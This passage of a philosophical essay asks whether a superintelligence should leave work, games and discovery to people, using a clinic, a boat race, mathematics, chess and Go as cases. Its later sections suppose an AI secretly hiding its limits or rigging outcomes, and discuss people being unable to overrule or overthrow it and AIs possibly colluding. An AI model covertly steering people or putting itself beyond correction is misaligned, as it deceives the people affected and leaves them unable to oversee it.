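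Bradford explains the value of achievement through perfectionism, the theory that it is good for people to exercise characteristically human capacities. Difficult activities exercise the will, and doing them competently also exercises reason. On this view, a nurse who works for a week to find the cause of a rash has achieved something even if the AI would have cured the patient on the eighth day. The AI's abstention can make the achievement more valuable, because a valuable product adds to an achievement's worth. Bradford also counts winning at chess as an achievement, so the boat race could qualify as easily as the work in the clinic.

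The helicopter is an imperfect comparison to the AI, however, because refusing the AI's help can make things harder for other people. A climber who refuses the helicopter makes only her own day harder, but a doctor who refuses an instant cure to exercise her own will makes the week harder for a patient who came to get well.

Bradford considers the objection that her view makes washing clothes with a washboard an achievement. She accepts that it is one, but says people usually have more valuable achievements to pursue and other demands on their time. She also notes that people happily bake their own bread and brew their own beer when they could easily get better. A superintelligence would remove many of those demands, so difficult housework might become a more reasonable choice. It would then be harder to justify relying on other people's illnesses for difficulty.

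*Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) objects that accounts like Bradford's focus too narrowly on the will. It proposes that an achievement can fully exercise any of a range of human capacities. A doctor who recognizes a rare rash at a glance may not have tried very hard, but her perceptiveness might still count in her favour. This broader account, like Bradford's, looks mainly at what the person does, so the staff could still achieve something even with a full backstop.

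The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm give results a larger role. Scripter explains their argument that automation can create an "achievement gap", in which people no longer play a crucial part in producing valuable outcomes and so lose one of the things that make work meaningful. Under abstention, the clinic has no such gap, because the staff play a crucial part in 300 recoveries. A full backstop creates this gap even though the staff do the same work. Scripter adds that the philosophers Knell and Rüther worry about a "striving gap", in which people lose the process as well as the result. A nurse can hardly strive to make a patient recover if she knows that he will recover regardless, though she can still strive to be the one who finds the answer.

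In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter distinguishes two versions of Danaher and Nyholm's claim. The weak version is that automation may cause achievement gaps, and the strong version is that it may leave people with fewer opportunities on balance. A full backstop at the clinic would illustrate the weak version. It would support the strong version only if the settlers couldn't make up the loss elsewhere, perhaps by building boats or raising children.

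Scripter (2026) argues that some people can't make up such losses. He grants that there are plenty of good sources of meaning besides paid work, and perhaps better ones. But people build their projects and identities over many years, and can't switch to a new source of meaning just because it exists. He calls this the accessibility problem. A long-haul trucker who loses his job to self-driving trucks may see that music is worthwhile but have no training or interest in it. Scripter uses "meaning whack" for the sudden loss of a source of meaning, which gives people no time to adjust, and "meaning wipe" for the loss of a whole kind of source, which makes it hard to find anything similar.

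This is a good argument for reserving activities that people already care about, at least for a while. A woman who had been a nurse for thirty years before the superintelligence arrived might get much more from the clinic than from the boat race, but the argument gives little reason to expect the same of her granddaughter. Scripter confines his argument to a transitional period in which many people still work, and he accepts that people in a later society might live meaningfully without jobs.

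His argument also reveals a weakness in the clinic. He stresses that an activity's meaning depends on the society around it as well as on the person doing it. Being a nurse used to mean being someone the community couldn't do without. The settlement can preserve the wards and the night shifts, but it can't keep nurses indispensable under a full backstop. It can under abstention, though the nurse would know that the community was going without something better to preserve her role.

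### Mathematicians and AI-produced proofs

Mathematicians are already starting to see what happens when an AI doesn't leave problems for people to solve. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluids. On October 6 it released hundreds more manuscripts claiming advances in many fields. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) says in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that AI can now produce papers much faster than mathematicians can check and understand them.

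Mathematics differs from the clinic in that hardly anyone suffers while a theorem remains unproved. Klainerman says that physicists and engineers rely on mathematical concepts and equations but rarely care about proofs. If so, an AI could leave many theorems to people without doing much harm. The moral objection to the clinic would mostly not apply, and the question would be whether people cared about proving the theorems themselves.

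Lederman grew up believing that they should. In his 2025 essay he recalls that scientists were heroes in his house and discoveries were the great prizes of life. He compares mathematicians with the polar explorers Roald Amundsen and Robert Falcon Scott. Scott was devastated to find that Amundsen had reached the South Pole a month before him. Only one person can be the first to see a place, so if machines make all the discoveries, people can't devote their lives to discovery.

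Lederman no longer thinks this would be an irreparable loss. He argues that a discovery matters because of what it brings about: the discoverer's joy, the understanding, or the solution to a practical problem. An AI that made the discovery first would take away the chance to solve the practical problem, but a person could still enjoy working through the proof and understand it at the end. Lederman thinks that understanding some truths, perhaps including mathematical ones, is good in itself even if someone else understood them first. He reads Akshay Venkatesh, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, as suggesting that mathematics might become more about human understanding and less about getting answers.

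This argument doesn't console Lederman much. He says he was trained to produce knowledge, not just to acquire it. He sympathizes with Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to a Google program and then retired because even the best human player would face something he couldn't beat. But nobody needed Lee to win at Go, so the program didn't reduce his contribution to anyone's welfare. His distress must have had some other source, probably the loss of his place at the top. The superintelligence's abstention in the clinic wouldn't cure that kind of distress, because the staff would still know they weren't the best.

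One reader of Lederman's essay, who works on the physics of quantum computing, planned to make cave exploration his life's purpose if AI made him obsolete as an explorer of ideas. He chose caves because the deep ones are among the last places where people can map something nobody has seen, though he admitted that good enough robots would ruin this too. An AI would give up almost nothing by reserving the caves for people, but it would have to avoid scanning them itself. If it had already mapped every cave and kept the maps secret, he could still have the adventure but not the discovery. Similarly, a mathematician can't be the first to find a proof that the AI has already found. A nurse's work is different, because she can still cure a patient even if the AI knew the diagnosis all along.

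Klainerman describes very different responses from 2026. In July, Jacob Tsimerman, one of that year's Fields Medalists, predicted that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, including at proposing conjectures and insightful definitions. Hugo Duminil-Copin said that OpenAI's October release had "annihilated" his field of research, and he worries most about younger mathematicians. Klainerman says many of them wonder whether a career in mathematics still makes sense. Grant Sanderson titled one of his popular mathematics videos "There's never been a better time to go into math."

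Klainerman sides with Sanderson. He thinks that people who expect AI to make mathematicians obsolete misunderstand the purpose of mathematics, which is to find important concepts and understand how truths are connected. His example is the general equation of degree five or higher. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no formula of the usual kind can solve it, but mathematicians have largely forgotten his proof. Évariste Galois later explained why no such formula exists, using the symmetries of the solutions, and his explanation transformed algebra.

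Klainerman applies the same standard to his own work. He helped prove that black holes are stable, in papers totaling well over two thousand pages, and he can think of no more important goal than a shorter proof that shows why the result is true. If an AI gave him a complete proof of something interesting, he would treat it as a starting point and welcome having more time for the part of mathematics he enjoys most.

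This is a good answer to the AI of 2026, if Klainerman is right about its limits. He doubts that it can invent new theories, and he calls Tsimerman's prediction irresponsible. On his view, mathematicians will still contribute, but through concepts instead of proofs. A superintelligence, by definition, could do both what Abel did and what Galois did, so mathematicians would have nothing to contribute that it couldn't. Klainerman doesn't say whether he would still find mathematics worth doing in that case, because he doesn't expect it to happen.

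Part of his answer might still hold. He wants to understand why black holes are stable, and he wouldn't understand it just because an AI did. He would still have to work through the explanation, at least until a machine could put the understanding directly into his brain. Another of Lederman's readers doubted that this would be enough. When Lederman pointed out that nobody gave up the high jump after the invention of flight, the reader replied that people care about a high jump because a human is doing it, but value intellectual work for the finished product.

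These reactions come from a few prominent people, some of them only days after the news, and Klainerman reports Tsimerman's prediction while arguing against it. Still, they suggest why mathematicians might react so differently to the same proofs. Someone who mainly wants to understand a theorem doesn't need the AI to reserve it and might be grateful for the explanation, while someone who wants to add the theorem to human knowledge needs the AI to stay away from it entirely.

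## Testing whether games and chosen difficulty are enough

A mathematician who wants to be the first to prove a theorem needs the superintelligence to leave it unproved, but someone who wants to win a boat race only needs the superintelligence not to enter. It can cross the same bay as often as it likes without spoiling the race. The race also avoids the moral objection to the clinic, because reserving it for humans doesn't keep anyone ill. But nothing of practical importance depends on who wins. If people can still find lasting meaning in games, a superintelligence would need to reserve very little for them.

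### The boat race as a game

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that games have no single feature in common. A New Statesman article (2019) explains that, on his view, Tetris resembles football in one way and football resembles Scrabble in another. The philosopher Bernard Suits thought he could define games. His book *The Grasshopper* (1978) is a dialogue led by the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who has played all summer and will soon starve. Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Mitchell, in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, complains that writers on games tend to quote this line and ignore the rest of the book. Suits also gives a longer definition with four parts: a goal, means, rules and an attitude.

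The goal must be describable without mentioning the game. In the settlement's race, the goal is to get a boat across the line on the far shore before anyone else does. Winning means doing this within the rules, so a settler who crossed first using a hidden motor would reach the goal without winning.

The means are what the rules permit, here hand tools and sails. The rules must forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. The settlement's rules do this by forbidding motors and hulls built by the superintelligence, both of which would be faster.

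Players have the lusory attitude when they accept the rules just because the rules make the activity possible. A settler who used hand tools only because power tools hurt his ears would obey the same rule without playing. The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) lists three kinds of people who, according to Suits, spoil games for others. Triflers recognize the rules but not the goal, such as someone who enters the race but sails in circles to admire the cliffs. Cheats recognize the goal but not the rules, and spoilsports recognize neither.

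An AI can't give people this attitude by reserving an activity for them. Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits’ Utopia of Gameplay*, points out that for Suits, a game someone has to play, for any reason, isn't a game. If the settlement made teenagers enter the boat race to keep them out of trouble, the race would be a chore for the unwilling ones. The clinic, on the other hand, would be close to a game if the superintelligence cured everyone the staff failed to cure. The patients would be cured either way, so the staff would be taking a slower route mainly because they wanted to do the work.

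### Suits's utopia and how it ends

Suits thinks people in a utopia would end up playing games. A prudent person, he argues, gives up something good, such as a free afternoon, only when she must to get something better, and she tries to make such sacrifices as rare as possible. Complete success would make prudence unnecessary, because nobody would need to work and people would do only what was worth doing for its own sake. Suits's character the Grasshopper expects them to travel, talk and lie on beaches until they tire of it, and then to turn to games. Some of these games would be activities that used to be jobs, such as building houses by hand for the challenge or doing scientific research with no practical aim.

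The last step is too quick. People sing to a baby or swim on a hot day for its own sake, and neither activity requires an artificial obstacle. Skepticus, the Grasshopper's critical disciple, also objects that people don't want to be wholly grasshoppers or wholly ants. The Grasshopper replies that the only argument against his way of life is that people who don't work currently die. A superintelligence would remove that argument by making work unnecessary for survival, but Skepticus's objection would still stand if people also want to be useful.

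At the end of Suits's book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which the inhabitants of utopia decide that if their lives are merely games, they are "scarcely worth living". They convince themselves that houses made by people are more valuable than houses made by computers, then persuade others, and finally pass a law against the computers. After a while everybody again believes that carpentry and science are vital tasks, and plays games only to fill the time between them.

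The settlement is uncomfortably similar to the case of Suits's carpenters, because its rules also stop a machine from doing work it could do better. But the settlers remember why their rules exist, whereas the carpenters recover their sense of purpose only by forgetting why theirs do.

Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020), an account of Deborah Vossen's work on Suits, describes his utopia as a choice between oblivion and delusion. People who see that their games are empty can stop wanting to live, or they can convince themselves that the games are useful. To avoid both, Vossen proposes treating the experience of being in the zone as the goal of life. A sailor who is completely absorbed in a race doesn't need to believe that it is useful. That absorption might be enough to make people feel good from day to day, and perhaps to make their lives feel meaningful. But slot machine gamblers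 also describe being in a zone, and hours spent that way don't obviously make a life meaningful.

Yorke objects instead that utopia would require a culture so unlike ours that we can't imagine its games, so we have no reason to believe that playing them would be the ideal life. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), the philosopher John Danaher's blog, breaks the argument into steps, including the claim that we would need a clear idea of these games because we have to start designing them now. The objection is reasonable against Suits's claim about the best possible life, but it has little force against a boat race, which people can imagine and already hold.

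Suits offers no evidence that people would despair on learning that they were only playing. Mitchell reads the chapter as a comment on how arbitrary the line between work and play is. If it is a prediction, it is about people who have nothing but games, and no chess player or golfer has ever been in that position.

### Reasons to choose difficulty

The philosopher Thomas Hurka tried to explain in "Games and the Good" (2006) why playing a game could be good in itself. The rules of a game make its goal hard to reach, and Hurka thinks succeeding at something hard is good even if the goal is trivial, a view close to Bradford's theory of achievement. For him, a task can be hard because it takes effort or because it requires a complicated plan whose parts depend on one another, such as choosing timber in autumn for a hull that must handle the following summer's winds. Hurka finds a further good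 in the players' attitude. They accept the rules partly because the rules make things hard, so they value what makes the game worth playing.

However, Hurka says that athletic success deserves less honour than equally difficult work that does great good, such as medical research or political reform. If he is right, a nurse who gave up relieving pain and took up boat-building would lose something even if she became an excellent builder. Hurka also argues that playing well is good, not that it feels good, so his argument would apply even to a champion who felt nothing on winning.

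In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes people who play because they value winning from people who try to win because they value the struggle. He calls the second kind of play "striving play". A striving player takes up a goal, cares about it intensely for an evening, and then drops it. Someone who only wanted to win a board game would read a strategy guide. A striving player may try hard to beat his wife at the game but refuse to read the guide, because he would then win every time and ruin the game for them both.

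According to Nguyen, players have to care about the goal while they play, since someone who doesn't mind losing won't become absorbed in the struggle. Afterwards, they can still admit that the goal was worthless. This gives Suits's carpenters a third option, because they could say truthfully that nobody needs the house and that building it was a good way to spend the summer.

It is less clear that this would work for a whole life. After a board game, a player goes back to her job, her children and her leaking roof. People may enjoy caring about something unimportant partly because it gives them a rest from important things.

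Danaher thinks people could do without that contrast. *Automation and Utopia* (2019) considers two responses to machines that make people obsolete. People could merge with technology to keep up, or they could stop competing and live in what he calls a virtual utopia, where much less is at stake. A chess club would qualify, so a virtual utopia needn't be a computer simulation. Danaher prefers this second response, one version of which is a utopia of games, where people could still master skills, cultivate virtues and make friends. He can reconcile this with his worry about achievement gaps by saying that people would lose one source of value, producing important results, and keep the others.

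Two of Bostrom's replies, autotelic activity and artificial purpose, support the case for games but are easy to confuse. Autotelic activity is anything people do for its own sake, such as dancing in the kitchen, and it needn't have a goal. Artificial purpose gives people a goal. A settler who builds a boat only to win, and would gladly skip the building, has an artificial purpose, but the building isn't autotelic for her. Her neighbour, who loves planing wood and also wants to win, has both.

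As in golf, the goal has to include a limit on the means. The superintelligence could achieve "reach the far shore" for anyone who asked, but it couldn't achieve "reach the far shore in a boat I built by hand" for the settler. Bostrom adds that an AI could design challenges that made full use of people's abilities, which technology might by then have greatly increased.

He told Clearer Thinking that some people will call these purposes fake, because nobody really needs the ball to go into the hole. Part of his answer is that people would come to care about things they now overlook. He compares subtle values, such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape, to stars that the sun hides during the day. He says it would be reasonable to give these values more weight once the urgent problems were gone.

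This may be true, but Suits's deluded carpenters could say the same about handmade houses. People would be noticing something real if the subtle values were there all along. But if people came to believe in those values only because they had run out of other things to do, the Grasshopper's vision would be starting to come true.

### Lasting consequences and easy exits

Yudkowsky doesn't object to play itself, but he thinks it matters in a race that the other racers are real, that people rely on their own skill and willpower, and that nobody has arranged the result. For the long run, he wants activities that are good to do, not just to finish. The boat race meets that standard, but relieving suffering does not.

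He complained that the Culture's games had no lasting consequences, but a game can have some. The result of a race stands, and the settlers may still be talking in forty years about the woman who won with a broken mast. Chess players still study a game that Adolf Anderssen won in London in 1851. As long as the superintelligence doesn't hand out victories or wipe the records, what people do will shape the race's history. But these consequences matter mostly to people who care about the race, so they wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted her work to matter to people who don't.

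The settlers also know that they could make things easier at any moment. A boat builder with a split plank and bleeding fingers could ask the superintelligence for a finished hull and have it by morning, an option no shipwright had two hundred years ago. She may find it hard to take an obstacle seriously if it is there only because she hasn't asked anyone to remove it. Yudkowsky imagines one programmer making a computer game harder while another writes a program to play it for you, so that the end result is a victory screen.

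Suits would answer that the builder can't get what she wants by asking for the hull, because she wants to win the race and nobody can win it in that boat. Mitchell quotes a talk Suits gave five years after the book came out, in which he imagined a football team so obsessed with saving labour that it slaughtered every opposing team. It could then score whenever it liked, but it was no longer playing football. The *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* similarly notes that the helicopter doesn't spoil the climb up Everest, because everyone knows that taking it is cheating.

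So the superintelligence can't make winning easy without destroying the race. But the builder could still stop wanting to win. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), in *Life Matters*, says people tend to choose convenience even when they know the alternative is better for them. He worries that AI companions and entertainment will crowd out the more demanding activities that give people meaning. People might agree that boat-building is good for them and still never do it.

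Marathon runners are some evidence against this fear. A runner can quit at mile twenty and take a taxi, but most keep going, and being able to quit doesn't seem to make the run hurt less. However, they usually have help from months of training, colleagues who know about the race, and cheering strangers. A builder whose sister expects her at the starting line has similar support, while a man alone in his workshop doesn't. Runners also can't switch off the other difficulties in their lives, and we don't know how often people would choose something hard if everything hard were optional.

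A superintelligence could also take the suspense out of a contest. The *Book Review* imagines weightlifting in a world where genes and training are fully understood. Each lifter learns from a computer exactly how much she will lift in two years, and the prediction is never wrong, so the gold medal goes to whoever doesn't miss a training session. Team sports would be harder to predict, but a computer might still give Boston a 78.6% chance of winning. The reviewer also worries that redesigned bodies would make it hard to say what counts as an unfair advantage.

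The boat race is better protected because it depends on the wind and rivals' actions, and the superintelligence could withhold its forecasts. If the settlers could have their arms made stronger, their rules would have to cover changes to their bodies as well as their boats.

### Chess and Go after the machines won

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one in 2016. Nobody reserved either game for people. Computer programs kept playing and improving, and people continued to hold contests without them.

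More people play chess now than ever before, according to an essay in Nautilus, which also reports that the website Chess.com has passed 150 million members and that in-person tournaments have grown. The membership total is a loose measure because it includes people who signed up and never came back. Chess also benefited in 2020 from the pandemic, which kept people at home, and from *The Queen's Gambit*, a hit Netflix series about a chess prodigy. So the growth is good evidence that unbeatable machines didn't end people's interest in chess, but it doesn't show that they made it more popular.

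Stafford argues in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that chess has survived because sheer performance isn't what gives it meaning. People like playing and want to develop their skills. They also know the champions as individuals, value the effort behind their skill, and want to see who the best human is.

Playing against machines has helped some people improve at chess. *Training with AI Competing Against Humans* (2023) studies the first commercial chess computers, which reached Western Europe in 1977 and the Soviet Union after the fall of the Iron Curtain in 1989. Players improved after the computers arrived in each place. The early machines were more useful opponents for people playing white, and people improved more with white than with black, which suggests that the computers were responsible. The results show that a machine can be a good practice partner, but the earliest models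 played like amateurs at best, so the results don't show whether people do well after a machine surpasses them.

The best evidence on that comes from Go. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, the professionals chose better moves and more often played moves that nobody had recorded before. The researchers used a Go program to judge quality, so "better" partly means closer to what a machine would do.

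Some observers think chess has lost something. The New Atlantis argues that chess, as a game without chance, gets its drama from daring and creativity, and that computers may have made daring players rarer. Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Obsolescence* laments the loss of the old habit of gathering around a board after a game to argue about what went wrong. Players can now feed the moves into a machine and see their mistakes at once, which the author doubts is as much fun. A beginner with a phone can also spot a grandmaster's blunder before the grandmaster does. Anicker (2025), who analysed 271 hours of chess commentary, concludes that AI has changed what the game means and who has authority over it.

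A superintelligence that did not interfere in the race could still do this kind of damage. If it told each builder what was wrong with her hull, she would have less reason to ask the old man next door.

Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in November 2019, at thirty-six, and told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that AI was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also fallen out with the association of Korean professionals over money, so AI may not have been his only reason. But in 2024 he told the *New York Times* that he had stopped enjoying the game.

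Most Go players never had Lee's problem. An ordinary club member already knew of thousands of people she couldn't beat, and AlphaGo was one more such opponent. Only players who had hoped to be the best lost something important. In Nguyen's terms, Lee seems to have played partly for what winning meant, and a striving player would have had less to lose. The settlement's racers had all known since childhood or for many years that the superintelligence was better, so none of them would have hoped to beat it.

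This is encouraging about games, but it is much weaker evidence about a world in which people have little else. Hospitals and other essential services didn't depend on chess, so Deep Blue didn't stop anyone from being needed. Kasparov's fans still had jobs and families that relied on them. The totals also miss individual losses, since they would still rise if a hundred devoted players gave up in despair while ten thousand beginners joined.

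### Which activities survive

Frey thinks people can go on finding meaning in an activity after machines surpass them if it is social and physical and has a tradition of amateur practice, but not if its meaning came entirely from professional prestige or economic necessity. Unlike back-office accounting, chess was always a game, even for the few who made a living from it.

Frey's distinction helps explain why Deep Blue did so little harm. SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026) describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which a public demonstration that a machine can do a task lowers the value people see in doing it themselves, even if they keep their jobs. Deep Blue's victory was a very public demonstration, yet people went on playing chess. An accountant might well react as Gans's model predicts, because she thought of her work as something her clients needed, whereas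 chess players had never thought of their moves as a service to anyone. Gans's result is theoretical, so it doesn't tell us how many accountants would feel this way.

The word "entirely" matters in Frey's claim. In a survey of 8,234 adults in four countries that is also described in SmarterArticles, a third of workers were intrinsically motivated by their jobs. These people might still find some meaning in their work after it stopped being useful. Mechanical watchmaking may be an example. In 1969 Seiko introduced a quartz watch that kept far better time than any mechanical one, and according to Nautilus, the Swiss industry was soon in ruins. It recovered by making ever more ingenious mechanical watches, some of which contain a device from 1795 that now only displays the maker's skill. The craft survived even though people no longer needed mechanical watches to tell the time. But the new watchmakers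 still had paying customers, and many of the old ones had lost their jobs.

Sailing went through a similar change. Ships carried cargo under sail until steam replaced them, and people now race sailing boats for fun. An activity once valued for its usefulness can become a game, so Frey's line between activities can move. It may still hold for individuals, since a deckhand who lost his place on a cargo ship didn't usually become a yachtsman. Even accounting has something like a sport in the Excel World Championship, where people compete at solving spreadsheet problems, but that would be little comfort to a bookkeeper who was proud that forty families got paid on time because of her.

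Go has one of the world's oldest amateur traditions, but Lee Sedol still retired because he couldn't get back what he had lost. Whether an activity stays meaningful depends on what a person got from it as well as on its history.

Frey also expects that where meaning survives, people will find it in the daily work of getting better and not in the results. He cites the golfer Scottie Scheffler, who said before the 2025 Open Championship that winning feels "awesome for two minutes". This fits Nguyen's account of striving play. But Scheffler also said that golf didn't satisfy the deepest part of him, and that he would rather be a great father than a great golfer. His example is weak support for the view that a game is enough, since he was the best player in the world at the time and had more reason than almost anyone to find golf sufficient.

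A tradition of amateur practice also takes more than leaving people alone with a hobby. Frey thinks that meaning requires institutions in which people earn standing, for example by turning up reliably, mastering a craft or teaching others. The boat race could offer this if the settlers let it grow into more than one day a year. A builder too old to race could teach a twelve-year-old to seal a hull, and the child would have a reason to listen, at least if the child wanted to learn from a person.

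## Checking who set the limits, who knows, and who can leave

Chess players chose to keep computers out of their tournaments. With a reserved activity, the AI deliberately stays out, and people might mind that even if they like the activity. They may care who made the rule, whether they were told about it, and whether they can get away from it. Who made the rule and who knows about it don't affect how useful the work is, since under abstention the clinic's staff contribute 300 recoveries a year either way.

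### Four arrangements with the same daily work

The settlers could spend their days the same way under four arrangements. The AI could impose the limits on its own help, or offer them and let people accept or decline. The settlers could vote for the limits and have the AI enforce them. Or the AI could hide both the limits and itself, so that people think nobody could do these things better.

| Arrangement | Clinic | Boat race | Raising children |
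|---|---|---|---|
| The AI imposes the limit | Patients stay ill under a rule they never accepted | The AI refuses to build racing hulls, whatever the racers want | Parents who want a machine's help can't have it |
| The AI offers it and people accept | Staff and patients know what they agreed to | Entering is like joining a sailing club | Parents can agree, but small children can't |
| People vote for it and the AI enforces it | Outvoted patients stay ill | Outvoted settlers can ignore the race | Outvoted parents do without the machine |
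| The AI hides it | Patients think nobody could cure them faster | Builders think nobody could build a faster hull | Parents think no better teacher exists |

The arrangement matters least for the race, since people who dislike the rules can choose not to enter. It matters much more for the clinic and for raising children, where the limit also affects people who only want the AI's help.

People could react to an imposed limit in opposite ways. In Conn's summary of Tegmark's scenarios, most people ruled by a "benevolent dictator" AI approve of its strict rules, while people kept by a "zookeeper" AI feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Tegmark imagined both reactions, but both are plausible.

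A vote gives people a say in the limits, but it doesn't remove the coercion. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives the example of a personal AI assistant that won't let its user buy meat. If this is coercion, whoever chose the constraint is the main coercer, because the AI only carries it out. So a woman with migraines who lost the vote on the clinic would have a complaint against her neighbours, most of whom don't have migraines. But she could at least argue with them and try to win the next vote.

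Accepting an offer requires understanding it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who exist to serve ants and get great satisfaction from killing anteaters. These humans end up breeding anteaters on huge farms and dropping them next to ant colonies so they can rescue the ants. The ants couldn't understand this even if somebody tried to explain it. A superintelligence might similarly stage the settlers' difficulties in ways they couldn't grasp. The settlers can understand a simple offer like "I could cure your rash tonight, but I will leave it to the clinic", but they would find it much harder to judge everything else the AI was doing to keep the settlement going.

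### Experiments on chosen and assigned tasks

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which predicts that people will be more motivated by tasks they choose. They argue that people need autonomy, competence and connection to others. Autonomy here means acting for reasons one agrees with, so people can follow someone else's rule autonomously if they think it is a good rule.

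*On the Importance of Self-Determination for Intrinsically-Motivated Behavior* (Zuckerman, Porac and colleagues, 1978) reports an early test in which some students chose which puzzles to work on and how to divide their time. Each was paired with another student who was assigned the same puzzles and times. When all the students were later free to do as they liked, those who had chosen spent more time on the puzzles than their partners did.

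Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008) combined 41 studies in *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes*. Having a choice raised intrinsic motivation, the desire to do something for its own sake, by about 0.3 standard deviations. The average person who had a choice was therefore more motivated than roughly 62% of those who didn't. The effect on effort was smaller, at about 0.2 standard deviations.

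These effects are modest, and some details make them less relevant to the settlement. The effect on motivation was larger for children than for adults, and larger for trivial choices, such as which colour of pen to use, than for choices between activities. It was largest when the comparison was with the most controlling conditions, so some of it may come from people disliking pressure.

The experiments also tested a different kind of choice. Even if the AI imposed every limit, a nurse could still choose the clinic over the boatyard, but she wouldn't have chosen the rule that keeps the AI out of the clinic. Experiments on picking puzzles provide little evidence of how she would feel about that rule after ten years. The difference between voluntary and forced retirement may be a closer parallel.

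People may also be happy to let someone they trust choose for them. In *Rethinking the Value of Choice*, Iyengar and Lepper (1999) gave children anagrams to solve. White American children did best when they picked the anagrams themselves, but Asian American children did best when they believed their mothers had picked for them. Neither group did as well when a stranger picked. Settlers who grew up with the superintelligence might trust it almost as they trusted their mothers, while their grandparents might see it more like the stranger.

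### Stable rules and case-by-case help

Yudkowsky thinks the way an AI helps can matter more than how much it helps. In *Free to Optimize*, he imagines an AI whose goal is for you to make at least a million dollars. It predicts you will earn $999,750 on your own, so it gives you $250 and leaves you to earn the rest.

If we treat "top this person up to a million" as the AI's policy and use the same formula as for the clinic, your work contributed $1,000,000 − $1,000,000, or nothing. If you had been the kind of person who would do nothing, the AI would have foreseen this and given you the whole million. It may look as though you made 99.975% of the money, because you would have had only $250 if you had taken the $250 and stopped working.

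Now suppose the AI gives you a million dollars whatever you do. You still earn $999,750 and end up with $1,999,750. Without working, you would have $1,000,000, so your work contributes the full $999,750. This AI gives you four thousand times as much money and leaves you more in charge of your life.

The first AI went wrong by picking the result and then doing whatever was needed to get it. An AI could do the same to the boat race without anyone noticing, for example by slightly changing the currents so that every good builder wins about once in ten years. The racers would sail as hard as ever, but the AI would have picked the winner. An AI that always rescues people who fall overboard, but otherwise stays out of the race, leaves the result to the sailors.

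Yudkowsky therefore suggests that an AI could help by giving people a world with better rules, as long as the rules are stable and people can understand them. He compares this to the legal principle that courts should follow precedent, which makes the law predictable so that people can plan their lives around it. People also plan around gravity, rather than praying to it, because they know it has no exceptions. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagines a superintelligence that sets up better rules, fades into the background, and eventually vanishes when it is no longer needed. He says this is only his guess, and that he wouldn't program it into an AI.

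Some of the settlement's rules fit this idea better than others. Everyone can understand "no motors", but "the AI takes over when an illness becomes life-threatening" requires judgment, since a headache might be a migraine or a tumour. One reader of *Free to Optimize* worried that any rules matching what people care about would be too complicated to apply without intelligence, leaving people under the control of an alien mind. Yudkowsky replied that people can predict a human judge because the judge thinks in similar ways to them, but he admitted that a mind smarter than theirs would be harder to predict. The clinic's doctors would need to predict fairly reliably when the superintelligence would step in.

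Rules also don't help if the AI chose them to produce a particular result. A superintelligence might foresee who would do well under each possible set of rules and pick the set that favoured the people it preferred. Yudkowsky accepts this, and would again say that the AI was steering your life if it handed out the million because it wanted you to end up with exactly $1,999,750. The settlers couldn't easily check whether the AI had chosen the rules this way. They would have less reason to worry if they wrote the rules themselves and voted on them, provided the AI hadn't influenced the vote.

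### Power that the AI never uses

An AI that follows stable rules could still break them at will. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks such power makes people unfree even if nobody ever uses it. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that one agent dominates another if it can interfere at will in the other's choices. He gives the example of a worker who can say what he likes about politics, but only because his employer, who could fire him for it, allows it.

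Sparrow (2023) applies this idea to superintelligence in *Friendly AI will still be our master*. He argues that people living with a friendly superintelligence would be like pets that run around the house only because their kind owner lets them. He thinks it wouldn't help if the AI asked people what they wanted, because the ultimate check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it, and people couldn't overthrow a superintelligence. *Digital Domination* (2025) says such people lack what Pettit calls "antipower", their own power over whoever governs them.

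The AI could try to answer this by binding itself to keep its rules, but a promise wouldn't be enough. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) explains Pettit's view that a bridled horse isn't free even when its rider lets it wander where it likes. The horse still wouldn't be free if the rider promised never to pull on the reins, because he would still be holding them.

A commitment is more credible when whoever made it would lose something by breaking it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) notes that rulers sometimes limit their own power to encourage their subjects to invest, and suggests that even an AI with bad goals might do the same. But a ruler does this because he profits from what his subjects produce. The settlement's superintelligence doesn't profit from the clinic, so it would lose nothing by breaking its commitment.

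Sparrow also considers an AI guaranteed never to want to harm people. He thinks people would still be dominated, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. Only an AI that couldn't act against their interests would leave them free, and he doubts people could build one. Fixing an AI's goals permanently would also make any mistakes in them permanent.

Another option is to let people overrule the AI. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a formal right to do this is worth little if people can't use it in practice, and suggests that a workable system would need several AIs that check one another. The settlers would then depend on the AIs not colluding against them, which might be safer but would still be outside their control.

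If the AI could somehow make its rules impossible to break, the settlers would no longer depend on its will. But they couldn't change the rules either. If a painful new illness spread through the settlement, the AI would have to leave the patients to the clinic even if everyone begged it to help. If the settlers could change the rules by a vote, they would have to rely on the AI to obey the result. A binding commitment can therefore make the AI more dependable, but it is unlikely to both satisfy Pettit and leave people in control of the rules.

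Even if Pettit and Sparrow are right, their argument isn't really an objection to reserving activities, because a superintelligence that did everything for people would have just as much power over them. Sparrow concludes that we have strong reason to stop research that might lead to a superintelligence.

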